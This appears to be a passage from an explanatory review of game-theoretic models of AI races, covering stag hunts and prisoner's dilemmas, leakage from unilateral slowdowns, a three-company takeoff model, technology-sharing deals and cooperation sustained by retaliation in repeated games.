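- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely.
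- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states and may be greater than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes a lead count for less.

A state either races, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes full precautions. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win. If both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The table gives the values of C, calculated from the paper's formulas, above which pausing is a state's best choice.

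| Situation | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gap, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| No gap, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| No gap, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1: frontrunner | always pauses | 1.4 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1: laggard | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty or a smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier.

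A capability gap gives the two states different incentives. At a cost of 2, the frontrunner in the table pauses even though the laggard races, because pausing still leaves it a 62% chance of winning and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. The laggard races because its opponent has slowed down. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The laggard would also pause only if the cost were at least 3.6.

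The assumptions that pausing removes all the danger and that the state that pauses can still win both favour a moratorium. The 15% figure is a judgement based loosely on surveys, such as one in which between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. Those answers do not show how much of the danger comes from racing. In the model, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck there is in the race, although the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

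The paper argues that states increasingly regard loss of control as harmful. It cites the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government AI safety institutes founded since. This is modest evidence, because a state can set up a safety institute and still want to win. Abraham and colleagues point to the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the argument from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

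Companies that care only about profit can also end up holding back. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and at high risk, only restraint is. (These results are for strategies that depend on the firms' current positions and ignore how they got there.)

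The intermediate range can be wide. If a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, the top of the range is twice as high as the bottom. In one example from this range, a leader that races from the start earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, but only 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing. Both firms would do better still if they held back together.

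### What the two sides disagree about

Mutual racing is an equilibrium of both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, so the fact that companies and countries are racing does not show which game they are in. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) grants that the competitors say they are racing and act accordingly, but argues that going fast is not clearly in their own interest.

Company leaders' statements are a little more informative. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Taken at face value, this fits a stag hunt, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going while the others paused. Amodei said that he would prefer such a pause, which fits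 either game, since players in both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. But he added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Players need enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a stag hunt requires only that they be confident the others will pause.

Much of the disagreement is about the chance of disaster and how bad it would be. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. The essay's threshold is also 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so a small change in either judgement can change which game the competitors are playing. These overall estimates also aren't quite the right numbers to compare with the threshold, because a pause helps only to the extent that it reduces the danger. In the example with four games, if there were still a 10% chance of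 disaster after both competitors paused, the minimum e for a stable pause would rise from 25% to 32.5%.

The sides also disagree about whether winning brings a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country months behind could be left behind permanently, so the temptation to break an agreement would be too strong. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that cooperation offers most of the supposed benefits of racing at much less risk. The example with four games is closer to Aschenbrenner's view because it assumes that a lone racer always wins. If the competitor that pauses still had a 40% chance of winning when disaster was avoided, a pause would be stable once e reached about 6%, instead of 25%.

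A leader in particular may be able to pause briefly without losing its position. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. The scenario's numbers are illustrative, so the twelve months are not a forecast.

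The competitors may also have different goals. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* objected that China mostly wants to spread cheap models through its industries, and that the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea. Abraham and colleagues also mention this possibility. If the goals do differ, an American pause would be less risky for the United States than models of a two-sided race imply, although cheap and widely used AI may give China other advantages.

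### Why a rival's mistaken belief matters

The models above mostly assume that both sides have the same estimate of the danger. Abraham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and note that differing perceptions would change the choices. Each side responds to what it expects its rival to do, and the rival acts on its own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

Suppose the true probabilities are those of the stag hunt, with e = 0.3 and d = 0.5. A knows this, but B believes that e = 0.1 and d = 0.2, so B thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. A would then get −0.3 by pausing and −0.25 by racing, so A races too. Each gets −0.25, when both could have got 0.5 by pausing. A's better estimate helps A only if it can persuade B.

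If the true values are instead e = 0.3 and d = 0.8, A does best by pausing even though B races. B expects a payoff of 0.8 but gets 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 each would get if both paused. A gets −0.3. B's mistake therefore lowers its own payoff by 0.1 and A's by 0.8, so most of the loss falls on the competitor that didn't underestimate the danger.

A race can start even if A is wrong only about what B believes. Suppose both sides in the stag hunt now know the true probabilities, but A wrongly thinks B is an optimist. A will race if it thinks the chance that B will pause is below one-third. If B realises this, B will race too, although neither has misjudged the technology. Evidence of danger therefore does more to restrain a race when each side knows that the other has seen it and takes it seriously.

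In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a related doubt between firms that cannot immediately see when a rival has stopped. Each firm is willing to stop if the other does, but suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. If it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If each firm is nearly sure that the other is rational, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

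## What rivals do when one competitor slows down first

A competitor that slows down alone changes how much its rivals can gain from speed. They may respond by speeding up, which offsets part of its restraint and leaves it further behind, or by slowing down too, which may leave it better off than before.

### A race with two speeds

Two actors each choose a speed, s₁ and s₂. Actor i's payoff is

3sᵢ − sᵢ²/2 − (s₁ + s₂)²/2 − (r/2)(s₁ − s₂)²

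The first term is what speed earns, and the second is what it costs. The third is a shared danger, which depends on the actors' combined speed and hurts both equally. The last term penalises both actors for moving at different speeds, and r sets the size of the penalty. (A faster company might look reckless to regulators, for instance, while a slower one looks outdated to customers.)

If the other actor's speed is sⱼ, actor i's best speed is (3 + (r − 1)sⱼ)/(2 + r). When both choose 1, neither can gain by changing speed alone, and each gets 0.5 whatever r is. Each would get 0.9 if both chose 0.6. Suppose actor 1 cuts its speed to 0.8 and keeps it there, and actor 2 sees this and responds.

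| Case | Actor 2's speed | Combined speed | Actor 1's payoff | Actor 2's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cut | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the cut, r = 0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.275 | 0.89 |
| After the cut, r = 3 | 0.92 | 1.72 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

When r = 0, the speeds are strategic substitutes. If actor 1 slows down, the shared danger falls, so a little extra speed does actor 2 less harm and actor 2 speeds up. When r = 3, the speeds are strategic complements. Actor 2 also slows down, because the penalty for moving at different speeds outweighs the effect of the reduced danger. The switch happens at r = 1, where the two effects cancel and actor 2 doesn't change its speed.

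Leakage is the share of one actor's restraint that rivals cancel by speeding up. When r = 0, leakage is 50%, because actor 2 speeds up by 0.1 after actor 1 slows down by 0.2. When r = 3, it is −40%, because actor 2 also slows down, by 0.08.

Restraint therefore reduces actor 1's payoff by almost half in one case and raises it slightly in the other. But actor 2 gains more than actor 1 in both cases, so each actor would rather the other went first, and both may wait even when restraint would benefit whoever went first.

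Actor 1 also has to stick to its cut. When r = 3, a speed of 0.8 is almost exactly the best speed it can commit to. But once actor 2 has slowed to 0.92, actor 1 could raise its payoff from 0.58 to 0.65 by speeding up again to about 0.97. If actor 2 expects that, it has less reason to slow down. When r = 0, an actor that can bind itself does best by committing to go faster. At a speed of 1.8, it would push its rival's speed down to 0.6 and earn 0.9, while the rival would lose 1.26.

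*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) distinguishes between strategic complements and strategic substitutes for ordinary firms, and the 1985 version includes both terms in its title. Firms' actions are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one firm raises what its competitors gain from being slightly more aggressive themselves, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. According to *Multimarket Oligopoly*, either can happen whether firms compete on price or on quantity. Similarly, knowing that AI companies compete on speed is not enough to tell whether they would respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down or speeding up.

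### Cutting pollution and paying for public goods

Environmental economists have studied the case of substitutes in detail. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts a globally harmful pollutant by more than its own interest requires. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains that each country weighs the benefit of less total pollution against the cost of its own cuts. When one country cuts more, a further tonne of cuts benefits the others less, so they cut less. In the basic model the others offset part, but never all, of the extra cut, so leakage lies between 0 and 100%. Hoel found that unilateral action could, at worst, raise total emissions, and concluded that environmental groups might be unwise to press their government for it.

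Trade can add to leakage or reverse it. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) divides a country's response to other countries' emissions cuts into free riding, a substitution effect as polluting production moves to that country, and an income effect. Depending on the relative strength of these effects, the country may even cut its own emissions. The first two effects have close parallels in an AI race. When one company slows down, a rival might feel safer and might also win over that company's customers and staff.

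Brandt describes another exception, in which cutting pollution costs about the same everywhere and one country privately learns that it is cheap. The country cannot prove this with documents, but it can make a cut so large that it would make sense only if cutting were cheap. The others then revise their own estimates and cut more. In the two-speed example with r = 0, suppose actor 1's cut convinces actor 2 that speed earns 2.6 per unit instead of 3. Actor 2 would then slow to 0.9 instead of speeding up to 1.1. However, the country that moves first is likely to be the one that expects the strongest response from the others, and so the one most likely to have overestimated that response. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the prize.

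Moving first can also be a way to avoid contributing. *Sequential Contributions to Public-Goods* (Varian, 1994) shows that people provide less of a public good when they contribute one after the other than at the same time. An earlier draft, *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (1990), gives an example in which two people value an amount G of the good at ln G and a·ln G, where a is less than 1, and each pays for what they contribute. If they choose at the same time, the person who values the good more contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing.

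If the keener person goes first and a is 0.6, they do better by contributing nothing, and the other person supplies only 0.6. The keener person will contribute when going first only if a is below about 0.37, because the other person would then provide too little. If the less keen person goes first, they contribute nothing and the total is 1, as before. A public good such as shared safety research is therefore best supplied when the person who cares about it less goes first. That person would also pay more to go first, up to 0.91 against 0.49 in this example.

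Varian also found that if each person first chooses a rate at which to subsidise the other's contributions, the only equilibrium is the efficient one. In the example, the keener person would pay 62.5% of the cost of the other's contributions, the other would pay 37.5% of the cost of the keener person's, and the total would rise to 1.6.

Varian's first mover benefits by doing less than its share, whereas a company that slows down first is trying to do more. The result still matters because a binding announcement may commit a company to low safety spending as easily as to high. People also respond less passively than the theory predicts. In a two-person experiment, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, found that in one version of the game people gave less in total when they took turns than when they gave simultaneously, as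 predicted. But some second movers punished a stingy first mover by giving less than their own interest required. As a result, Gächter and colleagues found, first movers gave more than predicted and did not gain the advantage the theory gives them.

### Three companies in a takeoff

Gan models this problem for the AI industry with illustrative numbers. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months and AI speeds up AI research, so half of all progress comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff.

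Using a powerful model and training a stronger one are both dangerous. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the normal rate lowers the danger at every later stage by about 64%. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them own. If no catastrophe happens, every company keeps a basic value, and one also wins a prize worth three times that value. A year's head start over two rivals who are level with each other raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%.

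Gan took the main inputs from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for US regulation. These inputs include three companies, 18 months at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research.

A company that delays by a month loses 0.25% because its profits come later and another 2.5% because its rivals are more likely to win the prize. It also counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. It therefore accepts the delay only if waiting a month lowers the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (Hazard adds up over time and, for small risks, roughly equals the probability of catastrophe.) Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, delay does not affect who wins, and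 the companies together count all the danger. Waiting a month is then worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
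| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes companies count all the danger they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. He attributes 65% of the gap to the contest, which is the average of 91% and 39%. The order matters because the contest and companies' disregard for the danger they add strengthen each other. A company that ignores two thirds of that danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to everything it gains from speed, including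 its chance of the prize.

At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the gap is much smaller, and the contest accounts for 69% of it if Gan removes the contest first, 20% if he removes it second, and 44% on average. These percentages depend partly on the method, because Gan fitted the contest to produce a fast race, so it had to account for whatever speed the other forces did not.

### What one company achieves alone

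Gan then holds one company to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same | Share of the common rule's benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals slow down in every row of the table, so leakage is negative. But one company acting alone achieves less than a third of the benefit that a common rule would, and most of that comes from its own restraint. If it cut its research to 0.06% and its rivals stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61%. The rivals' response lowers it only to 57%.

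The rivals slow down because the restrained company is practically out of the contest. Each rival then has almost a 50% chance of the prize, and another month's head start is worth slightly less than it was when the chance was a third. This depends on the size of the prize. With N evenly matched companies, a small cut by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times a company's basic value. With three companies the threshold is three times, which is exactly Gan's baseline, so the rivals there respond only to larger cuts. With four companies the threshold is eight times, and the rivals speed up if the prize is worth less than that.

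As in the two-speed example, the rivals do much better than the company that slows down. In units of a company's basic value, Gan's formulas give each racing company an expected payoff of about 0.48. If one company alone cuts its research to 0.06%, it gets about 0.38, while its rivals get about 1.01 each. Under a common rule, all three would get about 1.59. A voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

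Requiring more safety spending without limiting speed also achieves less than it seems to. If every company has to raise the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, racing companies raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with about 4% if a common rule also governed their speed. Gan expects the September 2026 White House accord to have this limitation because it covers safety audits but not speed.

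In the model, companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all immediately published every discovery about capabilities. No company could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance the frontier for all of them, so any company that added to the danger would bear the full increase itself. Gan acknowledges that in practice publication is delayed, companies keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. His model also treats the danger as loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the harm that outsiders could do with published discoveries.

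### Where the calibration fails

For some inputs, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes companies spend half their compute on capability research. The danger then falls in so few months that getting through them quickly avoids a lot of exposure, and companies do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as they can. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, companies in a nine-month takeoff spend the maximum of 95% of their compute on capability research, and removing the contest still closes 91% of the gap.

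The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push companies past a 50% research share, so the contest is not needed to explain that share. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, which is below this limit. He notes that the risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but readers who accept the surveys have little reason to accept his account of the contest.

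Companies in the model also choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot respond to a rival's lead or take turns slowing down. Their earnings from customers along the way do not affect their choices. Gan's finding that unilateral restraint achieves little is more convincing than the exact figure of 27%, because the finding follows mainly from the other two companies continuing to create most of the danger.

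### A lead as a budget of time

A company that is ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. If its closest rival needs six months to reach its current position, the leader can stop for about six months or move at half speed for about a year. If the rival speeds up by a quarter in response, it would catch up with a stopped leader in less than five months. A rival that depends on the leader's ideas may take longer, as the follower does in Gan's other scenario.

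A country's lead over other countries is usually longer than its leading company's lead over domestic rivals. Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B, in the same country, and six months ahead of a foreign company, C. A can pause alone for one month before B catches up. If A and B agree to keep the gap between them, B can pause for five months before C catches up with it, and A can pause for six. Coordinating with B therefore lets A pause for longer than it safely could alone.

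In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in written testimony that China's best models were several months or more behind America's. Anthropic argued the following month that the US and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, they would have to stop China from evading export controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises a 2026 report by the think tank IFP, also recommends extending the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks". Amodei likewise treats the US lead as limiting how much AI development can slow.

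Restricting a rival's access to chips can lengthen the leader's lead without speeding up the leader, whereas a leader that gains three months by racing also reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. A longer lead makes a pause possible, but the leader may prefer to keep its lead, especially if a large prize depends on it.

It is also unclear when a leader should pause. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the first three months cover about 4% of the progress, while the last three cover half the progress and contain three quarters of the danger. A leader that pauses early may therefore have no time left to pause when it most needs to. But whatever it learns about safety during an early pause protects it at every later stage.

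### Should the laggard stop first?

A laggard that is certain to lose might do better by stopping first. If it keeps racing, it cannot win the prize, but it keeps pressure on the leader. If it stops, the leader may feel able to take more care, and the laggard is then less likely to die in a catastrophe the leader causes.

The argument requires four things of the laggard's position:

- It cannot catch up at current speeds.
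- The leader will not slow down enough to let it overtake.
- It would rather lose to the leader than have a catastrophe.
- Second place is worth nothing extra to a competitor that keeps racing.

The leader must then be able to tell whether the laggard has started again, and must be confident of staying ahead in that case, even if someone discovers a new way of building AI in the meantime. If there are several laggards, all of them have to stop. A laggard does not need to be sure that the leader will respond, because a small chance of a safer outcome is better than none.

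That last point is correct only if the laggard has no chance of winning. Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to it, losing safely is worth 0.3 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance of catastrophe is 20%, whoever wins, and would fall to 12% if the leader took more care. If the laggard is certain to lose, it gets 0.24 by racing and 0.264 by stopping, provided the leader responds by taking more care. But if it has more than about a 4% chance of winning, it should keep racing. If the leader is only 50% likely to respond, a chance of about 2% is enough to justify racing.

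Few laggards have no hope of catching up when one discovery can change the order. The person who made this argument has since largely abandoned it, because progress may be too uneven for the plan to work and a short pause may not be enough to make AI safe. Trying to create the conditions the plan needs can also be dangerous, since a leader might race harder to make a laggard's position hopeless.

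### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

A leader can also give the laggard a reason to quit the race by offering to share some of its discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this deal in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

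In each round, two states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery is useful in itself and has some chance of leading to "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the state that reached it a lasting advantage. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both permanently return to acting separately, which usually means a race.

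If the laggard stops racing in exchange for the leader's technology, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents. But they will agree only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader refuses to share because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

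Lower stakes can make the deal harder to reach. In this example, when the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1 per round, the laggard would accept the deal however far behind it is, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything, as followers do in some patent races.

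Paying the laggard in cash to stop racing sometimes works where sharing discoveries does not, but the payments are hard to sustain. While the laggard stands still, the leader moves further ahead, until it has no reason to keep paying. The laggard would expect this and resume the race before that point. The leader would expect that too and stop paying even earlier, so the deal may collapse before it starts. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard can take it and keep racing. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to honor the deal.

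Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Several countries nearly able to build a bomb objected, and the final treaty also promised technical cooperation. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

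The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Stafford and Trager discuss. One historian they cite denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, and security guarantees also helped persuade states to give up weapons. Some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb, though one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. AI may be a harder case, because a discovery useful in ordinary products may also bring the laggard closer to transformative AI.

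The deal also improves safety less than a shared limit on speed would. It ends the laggard's research and removes much of the pressure on the leader, but the leader in the model still does research in every round. The model leaves out spending on safety, so it cannot show whether a leader that no longer fears being overtaken would use the extra time to take more care.

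## Cooperation sustained by the threat of retaliation

Stafford and Trager's deal holds because each state can respond to a breach by resuming the race. The same threat can keep rivals cooperating without any exchange of technology, provided they expect to keep dealing with each other.

### The condition for permanent retaliation

Suppose companies A and B play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until either company defects and then defecting forever.

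A company that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A company that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the cutoff is 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting only 14.

The threat is credible because defecting is the best response to a rival that will always defect. In the 1970s, the economist James Friedman proved more generally that patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single-round game, because they can threaten to fall back on that equilibrium.

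The discount factor also covers the chance that there will be no next round. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) pairs people with an AI player and sets T at 37, R at 30 and P at 17, so the cutoff is 0.35. The discount factor there is just the 80% chance that another round follows. A company that discounts next year's profits by 10% and sees a 20% chance that the race will be over by then has a yearly discount factor of 0.72.

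S does not appear in the condition because each company assumes the other will start by cooperating. If A isn't sure whether B follows grim trigger or always defects, S matters again. The more future payoffs count, the less sure A needs to be that B follows grim trigger. At a discount factor of 0.5, A should cooperate only if it is certain. At 0.6 it needs to be 50% sure, and at 0.9 only about 6% sure.

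### The folk theorem and its bad equilibria

Grim trigger is one case of a much broader result, the folk theorem, which concerns games that repeat without a known end. If the players are patient enough, any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that this always holds with two players, even if every threat has to be credible. With more players, the payoffs have to meet a further condition. In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player punishment, both sides hold each other's payoffs down for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation. A player that shirks its part in the punishment is punished too.

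In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure P, which is 1 here, by defecting. Many arrangements give both companies more than that. For instance, A could cooperate in every round while B defects in every fourth one. A would average 2.25 and B 3.5, and A would accept this because the alternative is 1.

Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) notes that patient players "can just as easily support" it as cooperation. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) observes that the folk theorem can be good or bad news. It is bad news in that a theory with so many equilibria predicts very little. The folk theorem shows that retaliation can make restraint stable, but whether rivals hold back depends on what they expect of each other. An outcome that the players like is also not necessarily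 good for anyone else. Economists use the same reasoning to explain how cartels keep prices high.

### Slow detection and decisive wins

So far, B has seen A's defection and responded in the next round. If it takes B m rounds to respond, A collects T for m rounds, and the condition becomes

δᵐ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

| Rounds before rivals respond | Discount factor needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
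| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extended the folk theorem to games in which players learn of each other's moves after a random delay. The players still have to be patient enough, and the table shows how quickly the required patience rises.

In an AI race, the chance that the race ends soon probably weakens the threat of retaliation more than ordinary impatience does. If a round lasts a year and companies discount profits by 10% a year, retaliation could take six years and still deter a defector. If there is also a 50% chance each year that the race ends for some unrelated reason, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and retaliation has to come within about ten months.

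A defection may also end the race. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a defector has a one-off chance, w, of winning outright in the next round, with a prize worth 100. If it fails, both companies defect forever, which is worth 10 from then on. Defecting is worth

5 + 0.9 × [100w + 10(1 − w)] = 14 + 81w,

while cooperating is still worth 30. Cooperation therefore fails once w exceeds about 0.2. If the prize is worth 1,000, it fails once w exceeds 0.018.

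More patience does little to sustain cooperation if the winner keeps its advantage, because it raises the value of a permanent victory as well as the value of the future cooperation that a defector loses to permanent retaliation. A prize of 100 is equivalent to 10 per round forever at a discount factor of 0.9, but that stream is worth 1,000 at 0.99. The threshold for w therefore rises only from about 20% to 22%, and no amount of patience can raise it further.

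### When the end is in sight

If both companies know that the tenth round is the last, they will defect in it, because neither can retaliate afterwards. They will also defect in the ninth, since both will defect in the tenth whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. Friedman and Oprea credit this argument to the mathematician John Nash, whose letter on the subject Flood quoted in 1952. Cooperation could break down in this way during a pause with a fixed end date, or in a race in which everyone can see that the finish is a year away.

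The argument requires each company to be certain that the other will follow it. In the early 1980s, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt can restore cooperation. If B might be the kind of company that retaliates even when doing so hurts it, A has a reason to cooperate for most of the game. B then has a reason to protect that reputation, even if it is not that kind of company. But Fudenberg and Maskin found that the result depends on what kind of irrationality the players suspect. By varying the kind, they could produce any outcome the folk theorem allows, however unlikely the irrationality was.

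Cooperation can also survive a known ending if the last round has both a good and a bad equilibrium, because players can threaten to end with the bad one. Benoît and Krishna (1998) treat games with and without a fixed end in a single model. Suppose the first nine rounds are the prisoner's dilemma, but racing is so dangerous in the tenth that the game becomes the stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is worth 5 and mutual defection is worth 1. The companies agree to cooperate in the tenth round only if nobody has defected before. With a discount factor of 0.9, a company that defects in the ninth round gains 2 but loses 3.6 from the tenth. Defecting earlier leads to an even larger loss. A very dangerous final stage can therefore sustain cooperation in the safer years before it, as long as both companies recognise the danger.

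### Retaliating by mistake

Rivals who cannot fully observe each other's actions will sometimes retaliate when nobody has defected. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that somebody has overproduced or that demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then go back to restricting output.

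In equilibrium, no firm in this cartel ever cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still respond to a low price with a price war, because cheating would become profitable if they didn't. During the war, each firm does best to compete as long as the others are competing.

Shorter punishments limit the damage from false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a false alarm in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, while a real defection always sets off the alarm. With a discount factor of 0.9 and permanent retaliation, cooperation is worth 23.8 instead of 30. If retaliation lasts only two rounds, it is worth 28.4, and defecting still doesn't pay. One round of retaliation would be too little to deter anyone. (In a laboratory test, reported in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, behaviour looked more like permanent price wars than temporary ones.)

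Temporary retaliation is harder to arrange in an AI race than in a cartel. A cartel can restore its old prices after a price war, but companies that have raced for six months because of a false alarm still have the capabilities they built. If the danger comes from those capabilities, it remains after the retaliation ends.

Having more competitors also makes cooperation harder to sustain. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* finds that in large groups with noisy information, play has to stay close to what the players would do in a single round. A handful of leading AI developers is not a large group in this sense, but the result would matter more if hundreds of organisations could build dangerous systems.

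### Two firms and a shared disaster

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma every round is the same, whereas in a technology race progress accumulates and the race may end in a disaster for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models both features. Each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between the two. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can strike only while the leading firm's capability is above the level that safety research has reached. The hazard, or rate at which disasters strike, may rise with how far capability exceeds that level. Until a disaster, each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

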